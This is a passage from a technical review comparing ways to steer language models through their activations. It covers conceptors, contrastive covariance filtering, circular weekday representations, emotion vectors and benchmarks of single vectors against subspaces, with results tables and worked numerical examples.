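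AND is hard to compute when examples are scarce, because one formula for it requires inverting both conceptors. A conceptor built from 200 activations, like the full covariance of a thousand probes, has no inverse in a space of thousands of dimensions. Jaeger's general definition handles this case by keeping only directions that lie in the span of both sets of examples. But two unrelated 200-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space usually meet only at the origin, so the exact result would be zero. The language-model studies below give the formula with the inverses, so their results for AND depend on how the software handles inverses that don't exist.

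A AND NOT B avoids the problem because NOT B has a weight above zero in every direction. The combination therefore keeps all of A's directions, with less weight where B is strong.

### The first use in language models

In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) applied the method to GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two older open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. They wanted the models to perform a simple function on a word, such as giving its antonym, without examples in the prompt.

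For each function, they wrote 100 prompts, each containing word pairs and ending in a word without its partner, as in "hot:cold, old:". They collected the last token's activation from each prompt and built a conceptor from these activations. The additive baseline used the average of the same activations. They steered the model on 1,000 test words and counted how often the first token of its answer was right. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy at the best layer and settings, averaged over five runs. "Centred" means they subtracted the mean activation on general text.

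| Method | Antonyms | Capitalise | Capital city | English to French | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20.5% | 93.2% | 32.0% | 18.9% | 69.7% |
| Addition, centred | 31.2% | 95.0% | 63.9% | 34.3% | 83.3% |
| Conceptor | 52.1% | 96.7% | 81.6% | 59.0% | 91.6% |
| Conceptor, centred | 52.8% | 96.3% | 85.3% | 61.3% | 91.9% |

Conceptors did best on every task. Postmus and Abreu chose the settings using test results, which favours the method with more settings to try, but with this many test words that advantage is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points. Centring helped addition much more than it helped conceptors, probably for the same reason that adding uncentred centroids worked badly for Shafran and colleagues.

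A conceptor also weakens the parts of the activation outside the function's directions, including those for other ways the model might have continued the text, whereas adding a vector leaves them in place. Shrinking the activation before adding the average vector would show how much of the conceptor's gain comes from this weakening and how much from the shape of the activation cloud.

Postmus and Abreu also tried three tasks that each combine two functions. Joining two conceptors with AND worked better than averaging two vectors. However, it beat a vector computed from examples of the combined task on only one of the three tasks, translating into French and taking the antonym.

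### Sentiment, politics and depression

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, the researchers steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on sentiment, political leaning and depressive language. For each concept they took 100 pairs of sentences with opposite poles, such as positive and negative, and computed one uncentred R from all 200. They tried both the replacement rule h′ = βCh and an interpolation,

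h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh.

With β = 0.6, the interpolation turns weights of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.01 into 0.88, 0.70 and 0.41, so it never removes a direction completely.

Because the conceptor includes both poles, it should strengthen sentiment in general rather than positive sentiment. The additive baseline therefore uses a modified mean difference, the average over both poles minus the average over random sentences. A second baseline adds the average activation itself.

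A classifier scored each answer, and the win ratio is the share of prompts on which steering raised the score. A win on a negative prompt appears to mean a more negative answer, judging by the separate results for the two poles. On 50 prompts, conceptors reached win ratios of 0.70 to 0.82 at most layers of Gemma-2-2B, while the additive methods stayed around 0.50 to 0.62.

These figures are the best of up to 63 settings per layer for conceptors and of only four for each additive method. If steering had no effect at all, the best of 63 independent tries on 50 prompts would average about 0.67, and the best of four about 0.57. The tries are not independent, so the true advantage from searching is smaller, but the results on 500 new prompts are more trustworthy:

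| Model and concept | Conceptor | Better additive method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B, politics | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B, depression | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, sentiment | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B, politics | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, depression | 0.57 | 0.55 |

With 500 prompts, a win ratio typically varies by about 0.02 by chance. The conceptor's lead is clear for sentiment and for politics in the larger model, but the other three differences could be noise. Additive steering reportedly did as well as the conceptor at layers where a single direction held most of the variance.

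The ordinary mean-difference vector did even better when the desired pole was known. On sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, it won on 64% of positive prompts and its reverse won on 72% of negative ones, while the conceptor won on 76% and 48%. Choosing the right vector for each prompt would therefore average 68%, compared with 62% for the conceptor. Most people who steer a model want one particular pole, so this comparison is more relevant to them.

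The researchers call a setting degenerate if it more than doubles the average length of the answers, which usually means that the model is repeating itself. This happened in 58% of settings when they added the average activation, 30% with their mean difference, 13% with the interpolated conceptor and 38% with the replacement rule. The interpolated conceptor was more stable than replacement, but it was weaker at steering sentiment, with a median win ratio of 0.40 against 0.52.

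To test the logical operations, they used multiple-choice questions whose options matched both concepts, one of them or neither. "Abortion AND LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the option matching both concepts from 0.29 to 0.34. "Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the abortion-only option from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only option from 0.31 to 0.22. For politics and sentiment, AND raised the probability of the option matching both but did not make the model choose it more often. They attribute this to how little the two subspaces overlap. They did not compare these operations with adding one vector and subtracting another.

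### Large variance may have nothing to do with the concept

Suppose joyful and angry reviews differ by 2 along an emotion direction, which gives the pooled data a variance of 1 along it. Suppose also that differences in review length produce a variance of 9 along another direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is then the length direction. A conceptor with α = 1 gives length a weight of 0.9 and emotion a weight of 0.5, so steering with it weakens emotion relative to length.

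A mean-difference vector doesn't have this problem if both groups contain the same mix of lengths, because the effect of length then cancels. Pairing the sentences, as *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* does, helps a mean difference for the same reason, but it doesn't help a conceptor, because variation in length adds to R even when the groups are balanced.

The researchers do show that the largest axes capture the concept. In the Gemma models, the ten largest axes of the pooled sentiment activations contain at least 95% of the squared length of the ordinary mean-difference vector, compared with about 10% for the axes of either pole alone. This is expected because pooling two groups adds variance along the difference between their means. The result was weaker for politics and in Qwen-2.5-3B, a third model whose activations they analysed but did not steer. We also can't tell from this result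 what else those ten axes represent. The researchers say that the conceptor also keeps stylistic and contextual dimensions, which they count as an advantage over a single vector.

At an aperture of α = 10, the conceptor is barely selective. Its weights for sentiment in Gemma-2-2B add up to 196.4 on average across layers. Since 200 sentences can span at most 200 directions, the average weight is 0.98, and the conceptor keeps almost all the variation among the sentences, including differences in topic and grammar. The researchers take the slightly higher totals for politics (197.3) and depression (197.8) as a sign that these concepts are more complex, but any 200 varied sentences might give a total close to 200. Their search for steering settings included much smaller apertures, which are more selective.

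An obvious control would be a conceptor built from 200 sentences unrelated to sentiment. If it steered nearly as well, the gain would come from weakening unusual directions in general. The baselines don't test this, because they use random sentences only as something to subtract from the mean. The control would also help test a second claim, that the average weight of a conceptor shows which layers represent a concept best. Across layers, this average had a correlation of up to 0.96 with the accuracy of trained probes. But the weights grow with the size of the activations, so unrelated sentences might produce a similar correlation.

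Postmus and Abreu address shared structure only by centring, which removes the shared mean but not the shared variance. Their test is stricter, though, because steering with a conceptor that mostly kept irrelevant variation would be unlikely to produce the right French word.

### Subtracting the variance that other concepts share

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) collect activations for many concepts and look for directions in which the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts.

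They first compute the mean activation of each concept and average these means to get a grand mean. For each concept c, they then compute the average outer product of its activations around the grand mean,

S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ,

where Σ_c is the covariance within the concept and δ_c is the distance and direction from the grand mean to the concept's own mean. For a target concept t, they form

A = S_t − r × (the average of S_c over the other concepts)

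and keep the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. The number r sets how heavily the other concepts count. If P is the projection onto these eigenvectors, the steering vector is v = Pδ_t, and the steered activation is

h′ = h + β|h| v/|v|.

The covariances therefore only filter the vector. The method still adds the same direction to every activation, unlike a conceptor or a transport map.

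Suppose there are two coordinates, joy and length, and that joyful texts happen to be long, so δ_t = (1, 1). Within the joyful texts, joy has variance 1 and length has variance 4, so S_t = [[2, 1], [1, 5]]. In the other concepts, the average spread is 1 for joy and 6 for length. If we keep one eigenvector, the steering vector depends on r as follows:

| r | Direction of the steering vector (joy, length) |
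|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3.3) |
| 1 | (1, 0.41) |
| 2 | (1, 0.14) |

The contrast nearly removes length from the steering vector, which would otherwise point mostly towards length. This works only because length also varies in the other concepts. If their spread along length were only 1, the vector for r = 1 would again be (1, 3.3). The method cannot separate a concept from an accidental feature that only the concept's own examples have.

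Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by deliberately biasing the examples. They used ten concepts, such as fishing or dog training, from the steering benchmark AxBench, and took about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. The unfiltered vector δ_t had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction of that topic, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector had a cosine of 0.07 and scored 0.543, 12% lower than with balanced topics. Removing the topic direction by hand, which requires knowing the topic of each example, gave 0.583. This is the best evidence in these studies that a method separates a concept from irrelevant variation, at least for a bias that can be detected from other concepts.

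The main experiments covered truthfulness, AxBench, personality traits and emotions in three models. The table shows the scores for Gemma-2-9B. "PCA" uses the directions in which the target's own activations vary most, without comparing them with a reference group's. SEA, an earlier method, keeps directions associated with the target and removes those associated with a reference group. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

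| Method | Truthfulness | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| PCA | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| SEA | 79.7 | 0.24 | 61.7 | 24.8 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| Contrastive, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

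The tuned method beat every other steering method in all three models and all four domains, but prompting did better on AxBench in every model. On AxBench, the projection accounts for 0.17 to 0.19 points of the tuned method's score. The rest of its lead over the mean difference comes from measuring the target against many concepts instead of one reference group. SEA, which removes directions without adding a vector, barely changed the models' behaviour. Xenos and colleagues did not include conceptors, which also reweight directions.

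In a study of 296 responses, 23 human raters ranked the five methods tested in the same order as the language model that did the scoring, with the contrastive method first. However, most of the responses were rated by only one person.

Some of the contrastive method's lead comes from tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r for each concept by cross-validation, but for every method they picked the steering strength that scored highest. With k fixed at 32 and r at 1, the contrastive method still beat all the other steering methods in ten of the twelve cases.

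The contrastive method's lead also shrinks when the text must meet a minimum quality rating. Without a minimum, the method raised AxBench scores by an average of 404% over the unsteered models, compared with 198% for Linear-AcT, the next best. Among settings rated at least 1.5 out of 2 for both fluency and following the instruction, the gains were 184% and 138%. This comparison covers the 32 of 50 concepts for which every method had such a setting. With a minimum of 1.6, only 11 concepts remained and the lead almost disappeared.

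For personality and emotion, cross-validation chose r = 0 in 7 of 36 combinations of model and concept, which removes the contrast by ignoring the variance of the other concepts. In those cases, the directions in which the target's activations spread furthest from the grand mean were apparently relevant enough without the contrast.

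## When is a single direction enough?

A single direction seems mostly sufficient for many binary concepts and for individual emotions. Weekdays are the best-studied concept that one direction can't represent. Gaussians, conceptors and transport maps all need more data than a single vector, so it helps to know which concepts require them.

### Weekdays on a circle

We can always describe a concept with two directions instead of one, so we need a way to tell whether the second is necessary. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a representation reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude might vary independently, while dog breeds would never occur together if each breed had its own direction and a text mentioned only one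 breed at a time.

A Gaussian is always reducible by this definition, because rotating the coordinate axes to line up with the Gaussian's own axes makes the coordinates independent. So if one Gaussian describes a concept's activations well, the concept splits into independent one-dimensional parts. The activations of an irreducible concept must have some other shape, such as a ring.

Engels and colleagues searched for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using SAEs. An SAE tends to cover a ring with many similar directions, because its training penalises using two directions for every point. The researchers therefore grouped the SAE's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In one GPT-2 group, the seven days of the week lay in calendar order around a circle. The months did the same in a second group, and the years of the 20th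 century in a third. The researchers also ranked all 1,000 groups by how far each was from being reducible, and the groups for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and we keep only each day's coordinate along the direction from the centre to Monday. Tuesday and Sunday both get 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday both get −0.22, and Thursday and Friday both get −0.90. Some other directions give all seven days different values, but no line can place every day between the day before it and the day after it. Steering has a similar problem, because the vectors from each day to the next add up to zero around the circle, so the mean-difference vector for "one day later" is zero.

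A circle in a plot doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly.

For the two models that could do the task, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation's five largest principal components to each day's position on a circle. They then moved the activation at the word "Monday" to the position of another day, such as Thursday, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday, so two coordinates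 were enough to control the calculation. When they tried points across the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

Engels and colleagues found few other clear examples. They don't know whether such concepts are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their search missed them.

### A ring or seven clusters?

A single Gaussian fitted to the seven evenly spaced days has the same variance in every direction of the plane, so the days and the points between them on the circle all lie at the same Mahalanobis distance from the centre, 1.41. The density is highest at the centre, which corresponds to no day. A mixture with one Gaussian per day would avoid both problems, but it makes sense only if the space between the days is mostly empty.

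Engels and colleagues saw hints that the circle of weekdays in Mistral's activations represents time continuously. "Very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times did shift the activations around the circle, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

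They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. The model represents the time of day along a direction outside the circle's plane, computed from early and late times. Moving the activation the same distance in that direction made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

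Gupta and colleagues then moved activations around the circle in small, equal steps at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase. At layer 28, the same steps changed the output smoothly, which may explain why Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), who steered in a late layer, reported gradual changes. Late layers are so close to the output that even a meaningless mixture of two days can produce a smooth blend of their probabilities.

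When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation usually stayed in line with one of them, rather than in the gap between them, and moved 21–27% closer to the centre. These results favour seven clusters over a continuous ring, at least for weekdays. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are already discrete, so a concept such as colour might behave differently. Part of the staircase comes from the model's output scores for the names of the days, but some of it remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those words.

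In Gupta and colleagues' test on web text, activations for the same weekday varied widely between excerpts, with a typical distance of 0.65 circle radii from their centre. When they put all seven days into each excerpt in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the typical distance fell to 0.23. About 87% of the variance therefore came from the surrounding text and was the same for every day. A Gaussian fitted to "Monday" in ordinary text would mostly describe variation in context, and the Gaussian for "Tuesday" would have nearly the same shape.

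### One vector for each emotion

In Shafran and colleagues' mixtures, emotions spread over several neighbouring regions. A single vector can still work well for each emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, where they computed vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, twelve on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, then averaged over stories and subtracted the mean across all emotions to get a vector for each emotion. Finally, they found the directions that accounted for half of the variance in activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, and removed these directions from the vectors. This step uses a covariance to clean a vector, much as Xenos and colleagues do.

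The vectors responded to situations that didn't name the emotion. For example, the "desperate" vector responded to a message from someone who had lost a job, spent all their savings and received an eviction notice. To test whether the vectors also influence behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had been as popular as its rival would then be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile".

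The better a vector's activation had predicted the model's preferences before steering, the larger this effect tended to be, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 steering vectors. The same vectors were useful for both detection and steering, even though the best directions for the two tasks can differ. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated the first part of the study with Llama 3.1 8B and also found emotion vectors that respond to implied emotions and correlate with preferences.

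Some of the detection results may not require a deep representation of emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the procedure with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors could also identify emotions in stories on new topics, even when the stories avoided the emotion's name, because a desperate character's story still contains words that often occur near "desperate". Directions learned from the stories did better than the vectors for the emotion words alone, but only by 0.04–0.13 in AUROC. This objection does not apply to the steering results.

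These experiments don't show that an emotion has only one dimension. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over all topics, so any difference between grief over a dog and grief over a marriage would have disappeared from the vector for "sad". Emotion as a whole could have far more dimensions. The 171 vectors sum to zero because each is measured from their common mean, so they could span up to 170 dimensions.

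Whether a single direction is enough can also vary within what we would call one concept. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that the number of directions involved in refusal depends on the context.

### When is one vector easy to find?

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that when steering with a single vector ("rank-1" steering) works badly, the reason is often that the researcher chose the wrong layer or strength. They tested 20 concepts, such as apathy and a habit of turning every topic to cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

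For each concept, five pairs of opposing prompts and 100 questions gave 500 difference vectors per layer. The average cosine over all pairs of these vectors, taken just before the model began its answer, measured how well they agreed. Layers with high agreement were usually good places to steer. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement reduced the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, and the best result hardly changed. However, restricting the search noticeably hurt steering in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept.

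Agreement can be low for two reasons. The five prompt pairs may disagree about the same question, which better prompts or averaging can fix. Or they may agree about each question while the direction changes from one question to the next. To detect this, Robertson and colleagues define a concept's granularity as

G = γ / A,

where γ is the average cosine between difference vectors for the same question and A is the average over all pairs. Since over 99% of pairs come from different questions, A mostly measures agreement between questions. If vectors agree at 0.8 both within and between questions, G is 1. If they agree at 0.8 within a question but only 0.2 between questions, G is about 3.9.

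In the second case, the average over 100 questions may still be quite stable, but a typical difference vector has a cosine of only about 0.45 with that average. Unlike the estimation noise in GCS, this spread is real variation in the concept's direction, and more questions would not remove it.

Concepts with higher granularity took longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and reached lower best scores (−0.46). Granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in each, so it is only a rough guide. Robertson and colleagues compared each vector only with other single vectors. Their results show when a good vector is quick to find, but a subspace might still do better.

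Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for simpler warning signs in 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability as the rate at which the model's preference for the desired answer grows with steering strength. Their best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = |μ₁ − μ₀|² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀),

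where tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. The formula uses the means and covariances of the two groups but ignores correlations between coordinates, so a diagonal covariance is enough to compute it. The table compares it with three other measures. The last column comes from artificial data in which the researchers knew the concept's true direction.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability, six models | Same, controlling for dataset | Rank correlation with recovery of the true direction |
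|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Average cosine of difference vectors with their mean | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity (how few random dimensions suffice to separate the groups) | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the difference vectors | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.42 |

Intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the difference vectors vary in, was the worst predictor of steerability. Difference vectors can vary in many ways unrelated to the concept, so a high intrinsic dimension is not a reason to avoid using a single vector.

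SNR may work partly because it also determines how accurately we can estimate the vector. With n independent examples per group, two mean-difference vectors from separate samples have an expected cosine of about 1/(1 + 1/(n × SNR)). For 100 examples, this is 0.91 if the SNR is 0.1, but only 0.5 if the SNR is 0.01. At the lower SNR, more examples would help more than extra dimensions. Bhattarai and Alhanai report only correlations and didn't test whether steered models still write fluently.

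### Directions, subspaces, Gaussians and curves compared

*MAxBench* compares single vectors with richer shapes on concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. The researchers fit each shape to a concept's activations, draw random points from it, and blend each point into the model's activations while the model answers an unrelated prompt. A good representation of "animals" should make the model mention many different animals.

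A language model scores the answers from 0 to 2 on concept presence, fluency and instruction following. A fourth score, also from 0 to 2, measures how evenly the answers cover the concept's values and categories. The final score is the harmonic mean of all four. The researchers leave some values out when they fit each shape to test whether the methods generalise.

Five of the methods fit an affine subspace, a flat sheet through the concept's mean activation, and draw points from a round Gaussian within it. MFA fits a mixture of factor analysers, and the comparison uses only the Gaussian in that mixture that best matches the concept. The spline method draws a smooth curve through the mean activations for the seven days of the week, so it needs ordered values. The table shows each method's average score over the concepts in Gemma-3-1B and its scores for days of the week in three larger models.

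| Method | Concepts, Gemma-3-1B | Days, Gemma-3-27B | Days, Llama-3.1-8B | Days, Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine, differences between class means | 1.59 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Affine, PCA | 1.58 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Affine, factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Affine, low-rank probe | 1.56 | 1.77 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Affine, linear probe | 1.54 | 1.79 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| MFA | 1.40 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
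| Single mean-difference vector | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| SAE directions | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned single vector | 0.68 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| Spline, all days known | – | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Spline, some days left out | – | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The affine subspaces clearly beat single vectors, but extra dimensions explain little of this, because the affine scores stayed about the same with one direction or sixteen. Unlike the single vectors, the affine subspaces have a centre. The single-vector methods draw points from a line through the origin, which may pass far from any natural activation. Removing the centre from the affine methods lowered their scores in all four models.

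The separate scores in Gemma-3-1B support this explanation. The single mean-difference vector produced almost as much variety as the best affine method (1.42 against 1.53), but it often failed to produce the concept (0.63 against 1.64). A round Gaussian, which scatters points equally in every direction around the concept's mean, scored 1.39. It did much worse in the larger models, so the directions of the scatter matter there too.

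MFA ranked between the affine methods and the single vectors in most cases, but failed on days in Llama. Using only one of its Gaussians puts it at a disadvantage if a concept spreads over several. But in Gemma-3-1B, MFA produced 65 mentions of countries missing from the fitting data, compared with 36 for the best affine method.

The curve was the best method for days in Gemma-3-27B, but only when it had access to all seven days. When some days were left out, as they were for the other methods, it tied with the best affine subspace in that model and lost in the other two. So even for weekdays, the standard example of a curved concept, an affine subspace steers about as well as a curve. Prompting beat nearly every other method in the larger models.

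### Five ways to estimate a subspace

MAxBench evaluates a subspace by its effect on the text a model writes. Naowarat and colleagues instead evaluate it using four measures of linear probe performance. Retention is the probe's accuracy on the concept inside the subspace, and leakage is its accuracy on the same concept outside the subspace. Purity is the probe's error rate on a different concept inside the subspace, so higher is better. Interference is its error rate on that other concept after the subspace is removed.

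Naowarat and colleagues compare five estimators. Multinomial logistic regression uses the weights of a multiclass probe, and linear discriminant analysis extends Fisher's formula to several classes. Centroid PCA uses the main directions of the class means. The covariance method uses the directions in which activations vary together with the class labels. LEACE, which comes from research on erasing concepts, adds a correction for the covariance of the activations.

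Logistic regression and LEACE found subspaces for gender in BERT with equally high retention, but the logistic regression subspace leaked heavily while the LEACE subspace leaked almost nothing. The earlier example with mean difference (1, 0), variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 shows why. The best probe has the direction (1, −0.8). If we remove it, the remaining direction still separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.63. If we remove the mean difference instead, the groups have the same average, so no linear probe can do better than chance.

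Removing the mean difference is therefore a better test for a second dimension than removing a probe's direction. But once the mean difference is removed, a linear probe will always fail on a concept with two values, however complex the concept is. Finding further dimensions would require a nonlinear classifier or a steering experiment. A concept with K values has at most K − 1 dimensions that a linear probe can use, so the seven weekdays could have six, and the circle lies in two of them.

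In tests on HuBERT, a speech model, LEACE had the best overall properties, but some of the information it was meant to erase was still detectable in new data. Several estimators found good subspaces for speech sounds, largely separate from the speaker's identity. None found a compact subspace for speaker identity that also worked for new speakers. A subspace fitted to known speakers can be too small because each new speaker may differ from the others in a new way, whereas speech sounds form a short, fixed list.

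### Direction and length

All these shapes describe activations in ordinary coordinates, where moving a point usually changes both its direction and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) argue in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that researchers should control the two separately. The same steering strength has different effects on tokens whose activations differ in length. For example, suppose we add a concept vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation. If the activation has length 10, the result has a cosine of 0.45 with the concept vector and is 12% longer. If the activation has length 20, the cosine is 0.24 and the length grows by 3%.

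They tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes worked about as well when every activation had been scaled to length 1, and a probe that received only the length did little better than guessing. The concepts therefore lie almost entirely in the direction. To steer, Aparin and Gaintseva use

h′ = β|h| (γs + √(1 − γ²) v),

where s is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and v is the direction of the part of h at right angles to s. The number γ sets the cosine with the concept, and β multiplies the length.

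Activation length still affected text quality. At γ = 0.7, a strong setting, making activations 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity in every test and had little effect on how strongly the concept came through. Since 20% was the largest increase tested, the best value may be higher.

Steering towards the mean of a Gaussian can shorten activations, when longer ones might work better. If a concept's activations all have length 10 and an average cosine of 0.6 with one another, their mean has length 7.7, so blending an activation fully towards the mean would shorten it. Points drawn from the Gaussian have the right length on average because random variation makes up the difference. Modelling the directions with a von Mises-Fisher distribution and the lengths separately could avoid this problem.

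Length within a subspace can be meaningful even if total length is not. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, uncertainty between two weekdays moved activations closer to the centre of the circle. Scaling every activation to a fixed length mostly preserves these differences, but forcing every point onto the circle would erase them.

### Signs to look for

Estimation noise can look like extra dimensions, so a researcher should first check that any apparent structure returns in a new sample of texts. After that, the following observations favour one shape over another:

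| Shape | Signs in its favour |
|---|---|
| One vector | Difference vectors from different contexts agree almost as well as those from the same context. The signal-to-noise ratio is high, and further directions don't improve steering. |
| A subspace | The concept has more than two values, and their means don't lie along a line. Values left out of the fitting lie close to the subspace, and different directions within it produce different values. |
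| Several clusters | Few natural activations lie between the cluster means, even after subtracting the effect of context. Moving between means in an early layer changes the output in steps. A separate shift for each cluster, as in CHaRS, beats the best global vector. |
| A curve | The values have a natural order, and inputs with intermediate values land between their neighbours. Moving along the curve in an early layer changes the output gradually, and cutting straight across works less well. |
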